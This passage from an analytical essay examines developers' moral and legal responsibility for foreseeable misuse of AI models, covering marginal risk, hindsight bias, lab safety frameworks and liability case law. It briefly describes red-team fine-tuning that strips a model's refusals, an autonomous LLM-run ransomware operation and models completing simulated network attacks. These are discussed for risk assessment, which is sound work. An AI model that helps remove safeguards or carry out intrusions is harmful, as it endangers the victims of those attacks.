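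KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that plaintiffs in a separate California case say users began giving Grok instructions such as "Remove her clothes" soon after it was added to X in December 2024. Image generation opened to all X users a year later, and xAI restricted it again on 8 January 2026. If the plaintiffs are right about the early requests, xAI had a year of evidence about how people would misuse a wider release.

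No reported ruling in St. Clair's dispute has decided what xAI should have foreseen. In January, a federal judge in New York denied her requests for immediate orders against the company, but told it to show why the court should not grant an injunction (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). The later rulings concern where the parties should litigate, because xAI says its terms of service require users to sue in Texas. In July, a New York judge refused to delay moving her case to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 20 October, a Texas federal judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit against her for bringing her case in New York (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026). The California case is still in California, where a judge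 declined in September to pause or transfer it (Konnath, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, 2026).

### Foreseeability in AI statutes

Legislators have begun to impose duties based on foreseeability that apply before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk will have to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use.

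The intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the provider has some control over it. The misuse clause stops the provider from escaping its duties by describing that purpose narrowly. A licence that forbids malware doesn't make malware unforeseeable, and may show that the provider had thought of it. The definition also includes careless use, so it is broader than the definition of misuse that Anderljung and Hazell adopt.

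California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, uses a much narrower test. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

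Lab A's six intrusions would fall outside SB 53's definition because they cost victims $3.6m altogether and are separate incidents in which human intruders direct the model. The lab was nevertheless almost certain that at least one would happen. The *Restatement*'s negligence test and the EU's misuse clause set no minimum level of harm, so a developer could comply with SB 53 and still be negligent about a harm that the law does not cover. Lawmakers can also avoid arguments about foreseeability by banning a type of system, as the EU has done with systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

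### Harms that nobody could have anticipated

According to one argument about civilian AI in warfare, developers are responsible for the reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems, whatever they intended. This is close to Uniacke's view of responsibility. Because AI makes many other technologies more effective, developers should expect armies to use civilian models in active conflicts and in hostilities that fall short of war. A company that labels its model "not for military use" has stated its intention but has not addressed the military use it should expect.

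Under this argument, developers can still release civilian models, but they should reduce their responsibility by having people with different perspectives test a model's capabilities, putting a hidden identifying mark in its weights, and monitoring and reporting military uses. The usefulness of these steps depends on the release. A mark may help an investigator trace downloaded weights, but it doesn't stop anyone from using them, and monitoring works mainly when the developer hosts the model.

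Critics worry that such a standard holds developers responsible for things they could not have anticipated. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) traces this worry to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer can neither predict nor control. If nobody else can predict its behaviour either, nobody seems to be responsible for any harm it causes.

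The problem is worse with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) identifies three sources of uncertainty in agents built to break into computers: what the agent will do, how far the effects will spread, and who will use it. Older hacking tools usually limited at least one of these. A network scanner might do unexpected damage in a power station, for example, but few people could get close enough to use one there.

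Much of this uncertainty concerns details that the law does not require anyone to predict. The owner of an aggressive dog can foresee a bite without knowing whom it will bite. Similarly, engineers may be unable to predict which commands an agent will run, yet know that an agent built to break into computers may break into the wrong one. Happe and colleagues' three uncertainties are in this sense reasons for caution, because a developer that cannot estimate a tool's limits is aware of that.

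The objection is stronger for a kind of harm that no competent developer had thought of and no reasonable test would have found. Calling the developer negligent would then be unfair, since reasonable care would not have prevented the harm. Krook would instead make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, meaning liable without proof of fault. This may be a good way to decide who bears a loss, but it abandons foreseeability as a test and doesn't establish how blameworthy the developer was.

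Whether a harm is foreseeable can also change after release. Suppose two developers release models in March, one hosting its model and the other publishing the weights, and in May a researcher discovers a dangerous use of both. The first developer can block the use, and is careless if it learns of the danger and does nothing. The second should not be held responsible for failing to anticipate a use it could not have known about in March, but it knew that publishing the weights meant giving up the chance to respond to later discoveries, so that loss of control was foreseeable.

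### Judging foreseeability after the damage

Assessors usually ask what was foreseeable after something has gone wrong, when it is hard to ignore the outcome. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how knowing the outcome affects judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a case about a city and a riverside property that might flood. One group of participants acted as officials at a hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should pay for further precautions. A second group acted as jurors after a flood, read parallel evidence, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to pay for those precautions.

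Only 24% of participants who judged beforehand wanted the city to take precautions against a flood, but 57% of those who judged after the flood found the city negligent. The second group also rated the flood as more likely. A third group also judged afterwards, with instructions designed to counter hindsight, and its answers did not differ significantly from the second group's. The participants were not real jurors, who would also deliberate together, but the result suggests that a city or a lab could make the choice most people would approve of beforehand and still lose in court.

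An attack is evidence about the risk, so some increase in the estimate afterwards is rational. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model had a 5% or a 20% chance of enabling a major attack, which averages 12.5%. If an attack happens, the chance that the higher figure was right rises from 50% to 80%, and the average rises to 17%. But negligence depends on what was reasonable before the attack, when the developer did not have this evidence, so the revised estimate is the wrong one to use even if it is correct.

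A dated forecast made before the release is the best evidence of what a developer did foresee, because hindsight could not have shaped it. It is weaker evidence of what the developer should have foreseen. If a lab gave an attack a 2% chance and the attack happened, the forecast may have been careless or merely unlucky. To judge which, an assessor can compare it with forecasts that other experts made at the time, or score the accuracy of a long series of the lab's predictions.

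Capability tests narrow down what a reasonable developer could have expected. Happe and colleagues cite the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. After such a result, a developer can hardly call a serious intrusion unforeseeable. The test does not show how many people will attempt an intrusion or how they will do against a defended network. A model's failure on such a test is also weaker evidence than a success, since an intruder with more time may find a way of using the model that the testers missed.

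OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on abuse of their models, which supply some of the missing information about misusers. From these reports, Happe and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information and debugging malware, and rarely for new kinds of attack. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that attackers had begun to research automated penetration testing. In July 2026, researchers documented the first ransomware operation that a language model had carried out entirely by itself. A lab that released a capable hacking agent between those dates had clear warning of the kind of harm to expect, although it could not have known when the first such operation would come.

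These reports leave gaps, because companies choose what to publish and can most easily observe misuse on their own servers. There may be few reports about downloaded models only because nobody was monitoring them. But anyone could read the warnings that were published, which weakens Lab C's position considerably. Because it cancelled its own test, Lab C didn't learn how useful its model would be to intruders, but it could still have learned from the reports that intruders were already using similar models.

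## Whether the harm would have happened without the release

If intruders were already using similar models, a developer can argue that the intruders would have broken in anyway. That claim is about the effect of the release, so knowing what the developer wanted cannot settle it. Under the removal test, an assessor imagines a world without the harm. To check the developer's claim, the assessor must instead imagine a world without the release and estimate how much harm people would have suffered.

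The two tests can give opposite results. If a rival has already published identical weights, Lab B's release might add no intrusions, even though the lab still needs the intruders' money to make a profit. Lab A does not need intruders, but in the original example its release adds six intrusions a year.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds. Without a release, there are 100 serious intrusions a year. If one of the three labs publishes its model, there are 106, so the marginal risk is six. If the lab hosts the model instead, there are 101, so the marginal risk is one. If the lab is certain to either publish or host the model, the relevant comparison is between those two options, and publishing adds five intrusions a year.

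Deciding what the world would contain without the release is the difficult part. Some of the 100 intrusions involve existing AI models. Suppose there would be 80 a year with no AI models and 104 with only Lab A's. Suppose also that a rival will publish equivalent weights in six months, and that a second set would cause no additional intrusions.

| Baseline | Intrusions a year without Lab A's release | With it | Difference |
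|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 80 | 104 | 24 |
| Existing models | 100 | 106 | 6 |
| Existing models and the rival's | 103 in the first year, then 106 | 106 | 3 in the first year, then none |

Comparing against a baseline of no AI shows how dangerous the model is in itself. Comparing against existing models shows what publishing it would change if no other developer released anything new. Including the rival's expected release gives the most realistic answer if the forecast is right, but that forecast is also the easiest part of the calculation to skew.

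A developer can avoid forecasting what would happen without the release by fixing the baseline at a past date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, does this for chemical and biological weapons. It puts a model in the second of three risk tiers if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the "tools available in 2021". Language models released after 2021 therefore cannot raise the baseline.

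### Harm added and harm brought forward

In the last row of the table, Lab A's release mostly makes harm happen sooner. How much harm this involves depends on how soon others would have published an equally capable model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

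AISI based the estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the networks lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

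If Lab A's model is at the frontier, and other developers would publish equally capable weights four to seven months later, its release adds 2 to 3.5 intrusions in total, at a rate of six a year. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. If the real gap for Lab A's model were 18 months, its release would add nine intrusions.

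Even a short delay can spare some victims entirely. Suppose an intruder uses Lab A's model to enter a hospital's old server in March, and would otherwise have done so with a rival's model in September. If the hospital would still have had the server in September, the release brought the same loss forward by six months. If the hospital was going to replace it in June, it would have avoided the attack without the release. AISI calls the gap between the best closed models and similar models without safeguards a "preparation time" because defenders who can use the closed models have a chance to fix weaknesses before intruders get the others.

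A rival's model also belongs in the baseline only to the extent that intruders can use it. A hosted model that refuses to write exploits is less useful to them than equally capable weights they can download. A cheaper model could also lead to more intrusions, even if it can do nothing new. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the older closed model Opus 4.5.

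### Measuring the difference

Because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a release, researchers can instead give a model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area, all with little or no experience of laboratory biology, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

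For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

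In the group with language models, 5.2% (four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group with the internet alone. The difference could easily be chance. The models seemed more useful for individual steps. For example, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

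The trial is weak evidence that language models add no risk. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They used models from mid-2025 and say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial still gives developers a reason to doubt forecasts based on test scores, because specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with language models would succeed.

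The choice of control group also limits how well the study can inform a release decision. Hong and colleagues compared access to several language models with access to none. To measure what one more model adds, researchers would have to give the control group the models that people can already use.

A trial also measures only part of the marginal risk. If N is the number of people who attempt a harmful act and p is the share who succeed, the marginal risk is

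N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀

where 1 stands for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it. Suppose 1,000 intruders make one attempt each and 10% succeed, which gives the usual 100 intrusions. A release could add six by raising the success rate to 10.6%, or by tempting another 60 people to try at the old rate. A trial that pays everyone to attempt the task can detect only the change in the success rate.

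Trials of this length are too slow for most release decisions, so developers usually compare models' test scores. This is harder with open weights, because attackers can retrain the model before using it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this before it published gpt-oss. The researchers acted as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, gave it further training in biology or cybersecurity, and compared its scores with those of existing models.

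In biology, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests, and level with or slightly above the best open models. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of biological risk, and said this finding contributed to the decision to release it.

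The comparison could be wrong in either direction. The researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with the others and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But an attacker with better training data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss. The comparison also covers only models available at the time. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was getting about a third of the way through a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network.

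### When a rival's release lowers the safeguards

A developer can use marginal risk to decide how well to guard a model as well as whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers the case where another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

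- the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, and quoted the company's shorter summary that "we may adjust our requirements". The clause's current status is uncertain. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements, such as safety cases, that the company had added by November.

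Other developers have used the same reasoning. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would add little to the risk. Anthropic said that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Meta's February 2025 framework included the comparison in its risk thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that wording, a model can stay out of the highest risk category because existing tools already enable the same attack, without any separate decision to relax the rules. Outsiders can check OpenAI's use of its clause more easily because the company has to announce it.

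It can be hard to confirm that a rival's model is equally dangerous. CFG contrasts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company thought might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, with R1, whose weights DeepSeek published. By July 2025, an updated R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. But those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, and Anthropic had not disclosed its own tests, so scores like these would not justify weaker safeguards for Opus 4.

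The condition about overall risk has a different weakness, because a developer applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose there are 100 intrusions a year, and ten developers publish models in turn, each raising the current total by 5%. After the tenth release, the total is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. Intrusions have risen by 63%, although each developer could truthfully report an increase of only 5%.

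Outsiders might not notice any single step. If intrusions happen independently, a yearly count that averages 100 will often vary by ten or so in either direction by chance, which would hide an increase of five. The philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a similar case in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can tell the difference that any one bandit makes, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small to notice.

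Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level. One way to do this is to cap the total. If regulators allowed intrusions to rise no more than 20% above the original 100, the first three releases would fit under the cap and the fourth would exceed it, at about 122. This would limit the harm, but it would also reward developers for publishing early, since the fourth release is no worse than the first. A fixed baseline can be unfair to latecomers in the same way. An eleventh developer whose model added nothing would still face a total 63% above the baseline, with the whole increase due to other developers' releases.

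### "Someone else would do it"

Developers who expect a rival to publish sometimes argue that they may as well publish first. Bernard Williams discusses this kind of argument in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with young children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the research will continue anyway and the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more enthusiasm.

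If only results matter, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thinks this answer leaves out George's integrity. On this view, George is as responsible for what he fails to stop someone else doing as for what he does himself, and he must set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful.

A lab that publishes a model has a weaker excuse than George would have for taking the job. There is only one job, so George could say that he was making things better by keeping the other chemist out. Lab A doesn't stop a rival from publishing its weights by publishing its own, and intruders can choose whichever model has the weaker safeguards. Lab A can say at most that its release adds nothing to the rival's.

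Supporters of the excuse reply that if an equivalent model is already available everywhere, withholding Lab A's model would lose the lab $6m and deprive lawful users of a product without making any victim safer. Anderljung and Hazell would call this an unfavourable Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Glover accepts the excuse in some cases, because someone who judges acts by their results has no reason to object to an act that really changes nothing. A lab might still refuse on principle, as Williams would allow George to do, but it could not claim that refusing protects anyone.

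This reply is strong when the rival's model is already public, but much weaker when the lab is only predicting that somebody will publish. Suppose Lab A thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival is about to publish equivalent weights. If the rival does, victims lose the same amount whether Lab A publishes or hosts. If the rival doesn't, publishing leads to five more intrusions than hosting, at $600,000 each. The expected extra loss to victims is therefore $3m × (1 − *q*). Publishing earns Lab A $1m more than hosting, assuming that the rival does not affect its income. Even on a crude count that treats the lab's money and the victims' money as equal, the extra loss is greater than the extra income whenever *q* is below two-thirds, so saying that someone else might publish is not enough.

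Labs can also make the prediction come true by acting on it. Suppose Lab A and a rival are each about to publish equivalent weights, but each would host its model instead if it expected the other to do so. Each publishes because it expects the other to publish, and each can then correctly say that its own release made no difference. Yet the two releases together add six intrusions a year, most of which the labs could have prevented by both hosting their models. OpenAI's clause partly avoids this problem because it applies only after the company has confirmed another developer's action. If both labs followed that rule, neither could relax its safeguards merely because it expected the other to do so.

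## Legal tests for those who supply tools that others misuse

Makers of video recorders, guns and file-sharing programs have been taken to court over what their customers did with those products. The rules that courts and legislatures have applied to such suppliers differ mainly in what a claimant or prosecutor must prove. Some make a supplier liable only if it set out to promote the misuse, while others require only that it had reason to know what its product could do and took too few precautions. Most of these rules concern copyright, guns or sexual images, so a court could apply them to computer intrusions only by analogy.

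### Purpose shown by promotion or design

American copyright law has dealt with this problem for more than a century. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a company filmed the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to dealers, and theatres showed it to paying audiences. The company argued that it had only sold the film, but the Supreme Court held it liable because it had advertised the film for this use. The Court contrasted this with the case of a liquor seller, who does not become an accomplice merely by knowing or supposing that a buyer plans something unlawful (quoted in Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

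In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Court ruled five to four for Sony, borrowing a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is at least capable of substantial lawful uses. The Betamax had two: recording programmes whose broadcasters did not mind, including the main sports leagues, and recording other programmes to watch later, which the majority thought was fair use.

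Ochoa points out that the Court worded this test three ways in three consecutive sentences. A product might have to be widely used for legitimate purposes, capable of substantial lawful uses, or capable of commercially significant ones. The differences could matter for a model that would help honest programmers but whose paying customers are mostly intruders, because it would easily pass the second version but could fail the first.

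In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court rejected a literal reading of *Sony* that would protect a supplier who hoped for misuse as long as the product also had a substantial lawful use. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files from each other's computers. Like a lab that has published its weights, they had no control over the programs afterwards. The Court explained that under *Sony*, judges may not infer a guilty purpose from a product's design or distribution alone, but they may use other evidence that the supplier wanted people to infringe.

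The Court found three kinds of evidence of intent. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing a copyright case. They had not tried to develop filters. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the programs more, and most of that use was infringing. The Court added that neither the missing filters nor the advertising income would have been enough alone. Under *Grokster*, Lab B's dependence on intruders' money would count against it only if it had also done something to attract them.

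The Court narrowed the law further on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox sells internet connections, and record companies sued it because its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for it. Many of the notices may have concerned the same subscribers. A jury awarded the record companies $1bn.

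All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- The provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider sold a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

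A supplier is not liable merely because it knows that particular customers infringe and continues to serve them. The majority found no sign that Cox had promoted infringement and noted that Cox had discouraged it by sending warnings and suspending accounts. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) compares the two routes to liability with the two kinds of indirect infringement in the patent statute.

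Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the record companies could not prove that it intended to help infringers. But she thought the majority had ignored earlier decisions by allowing only two routes to liability. She warned that internet providers would no longer face a realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew or did about infringement. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, she would have relied on the general law of aiding and abetting, under which a supplier's knowledge can matter more.

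Neither route makes Lab A liable. It forecast six added intrusions a year, but it did not encourage them, and its model has a $10m lawful market. Lab B expects $3m from lawful users, so its model also has substantial lawful uses and is not tailored to intrusion. Whether Lab B induced the break-ins depends on how it won the intruders' business. Its position resembles Grokster's if it wrote guides for them, and is closer to Cox's if they came unsolicited and paid for the same support as everyone else.

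Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, expects lawyers to cite *Cox* in disputes about AI systems that go wrong in ways nobody designed. The comparison is imperfect because Cox supplied a connection and could not directly control what subscribers did with it, whereas a developer chooses what to train its model to do and can refuse individual requests if it hosts the model. A judge could also reasonably demand more care from a supplier whose customers shut down hospitals than from one whose customers copy songs.

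In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court required knowledge of the infringement, but held that wilful blindness could substitute for it. The company had to believe that infringement was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Recklessness was not enough. Lab C might meet both conditions if its managers cancelled the misuse test because they expected bad news. But under *Cox* knowledge does not establish liability, so Lab C would not be liable even if a court treated it as having known everything the test would have revealed.

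### Helping someone commit a wrong

The law of aiding and abetting applies to many kinds of wrongdoing, so it is a closer guide to computer intrusion than copyright law is. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 Istanbul nightclub attack claimed by Islamic State sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family relied on a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives the attackers substantial assistance, and alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money.

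The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires consciously and culpably taking part in another person's wrong, and that the companies had treated Islamic State much like their billions of other users. Their recommendation programs matched content to people regardless of what the content was. The companies had failed to remove the group's accounts, but the Court was reluctant to treat a failure to act as help when they had no separate duty to act.

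Under this test, the more direct and extensive a supplier's help to a wrongdoer, the less guilty the supplier's state of mind has to be for liability. The Court also left open the possibility of liability for someone who supplies ordinary services in an unusual way, or who sells goods so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to helping with a foreseeable attack. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order company that had offered bulk discounts and sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have needed.

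*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied similar reasoning to a physical product. Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that drug cartels had used there. A 2005 statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits about criminal misuse, but makes an exception for those who knowingly break the laws on gun sales. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

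The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. It was willing to accept that the gun makers knew some dealers broke the law, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. The makers sold mostly to independent distributors and did not favour the corrupt dealers. Mexico also complained that they gave some guns Spanish-language names and designs to appeal to the cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that these could also appeal to many law-abiding buyers.

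Lab A would probably have a good defence under both decisions. It knows that some people will misuse its model, but it gives intruders nothing it does not give everyone else. If a gang had named three hospitals it would attack with the weights, the lab would know about a specific wrong. Mexico could not show that the gun makers had such knowledge. Even then, a claimant would have to prove that the lab published the weights partly to help the gang, or that it helped the gang so directly that weaker evidence of its purpose would be enough.

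Lab B's case depends on the technical support. An engineer who repairs an exploit after a customer complains that a bank's defences blocked it is helping with a particular crime. The lab could not easily compare itself to a company whose recommendation program cannot distinguish terrorists' videos from other videos. By contrast, a manual explaining to all users how to run the model would resemble the gun makers' ordinary sales.

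These decisions reassure companies that sell to the public, but they also give developers an awkward incentive to release models indiscriminately, because the less selective a developer is, the less it seems to help anyone in particular. A developer that vets its users and monitors their requests is better able to prevent misuse, but it is also more likely to acquire the specific knowledge that could make continued service a crime. The best answer to this problem is that the developer can protect itself by cutting off a user it learns is misusing the model.

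### Things made or adapted for abuse

British legislators have taken a different approach to programs that generate sexual images. Two provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow prosecutors to bring a case against someone who makes or supplies such a program without proving that anyone has created an image with it. Each provision applies to a "thing", which includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. The last phrase appears broad enough to cover a model's weights.

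Under Section 72, it is a crime to make or adapt a thing for use in creating images of child sexual abuse or in making them easier to create. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The section specifies no mental state for the prosecution to prove, but the phrase "for use" suggests that the maker must have had this use in mind. A person who possesses or supplies the thing has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who makes or adapts it has no equivalent defence, which also suggests that Parliament was thinking of people who do so for that purpose. A supplier that avoided looking could not safely rely on ignorance, because a person may have cause to suspect something without confirming it. Other defences protect people who act to prevent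 or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom.

Neither section mentions general-purpose models. An image model trained on a wide range of photographs can sometimes produce abuse images, but developers do not ordinarily make such models for that purpose. Someone who downloads the weights and retrains them on abuse images has adapted the model and commits the offence. The original developer does not commit it merely because publishing the weights made the retraining possible, unless a court interprets "facilitating" very broadly. Section 72 had not come into force by 28 July 2026, and no date had been set.

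Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools that generate fake intimate images of a person. A tool counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. A developer who sincerely believed that its "undressing" app was for fashion designers could therefore still be liable. The maximum sentence is three years.

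The defence also requires more than ignorance. The developer must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to make images of a person without consent. A developer of a general-purpose image model would normally first argue that a reasonable person would not regard the model as an intimate-image generator. It would need the defence only if that argument failed, perhaps because it had advertised a mode for sexual images or kept offering a feature after learning that most people used it to undress strangers. Under *Cox*, by contrast, a service with substantial lawful uses that did not promote misuse would avoid liability even without taking such steps.

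Both provisions also protect websites that store what their users upload. A platform that hosts model weights commits no offence if it did not know a file was a generator and, on finding out, promptly removes it or disables access. A manager who consents to or connives in a company's offence can be guilty too.

In England, section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone will use it to break into a computer. It is also a crime to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in this way. An article can be a program or data.

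On a literal reading, the second offence could apply to Lab A, which is almost certain that somebody will use its weights for a serious intrusion. But the same reading would make criminals of people who publish the network scanners and password testers that security staff use every day, since almost any widely used security tool is likely to help an intruder somewhere. Under official guidance, prosecutors therefore consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely people use it lawfully. These factors protect Lab A in practice, but the protection depends on a prosecutor's judgement rather than the wording of the offence.

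### Purpose or missing safeguards

The European Union has added a ban on similar image generators to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the Act prohibits. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers intimate or sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider can break it by supplying a system for the purpose of creating such material, or by supplying a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from creating it.

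The first limb resembles *Grokster* because it depends on what the supplier is trying to bring about. The second does not require a bad purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose image generator to advertising agencies, and does not want it abused, can still break the rule by failing to install reasonable protections. The EU ban makes missing precautions a separate ground of liability, whereas under section 99 they matter only once a reasonable person would consider the product an intimate-image generator.

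A company that breaches Article 5 of the AI Act can be fined up to €35m or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its duties, but not from Article 5, so publishing a system free of charge is no defence.

Developers of open models have a strong objection to the second limb. Users can retrain the weights, so a safety measure that was reasonable at release may be gone a day later. If "reasonable" means that the measure must survive retraining, the limb comes close to banning open image models that can produce realistic people. If it means only that the measure worked in the published version, a developer can comply by using a protection it knows will not last. A sensible middle course would be to require methods that are harder to undo, such as removing sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. That would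 make the models less useful to some lawful users, such as medical illustrators.

A developer that publishes only weights can also argue that the ban does not apply to it, because Article 5 regulates AI systems and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. Weights alone have no interface through which a user could request an image. The argument is weaker for a company that publishes the weights with a program for running them, and it does not protect whoever builds the finished app.

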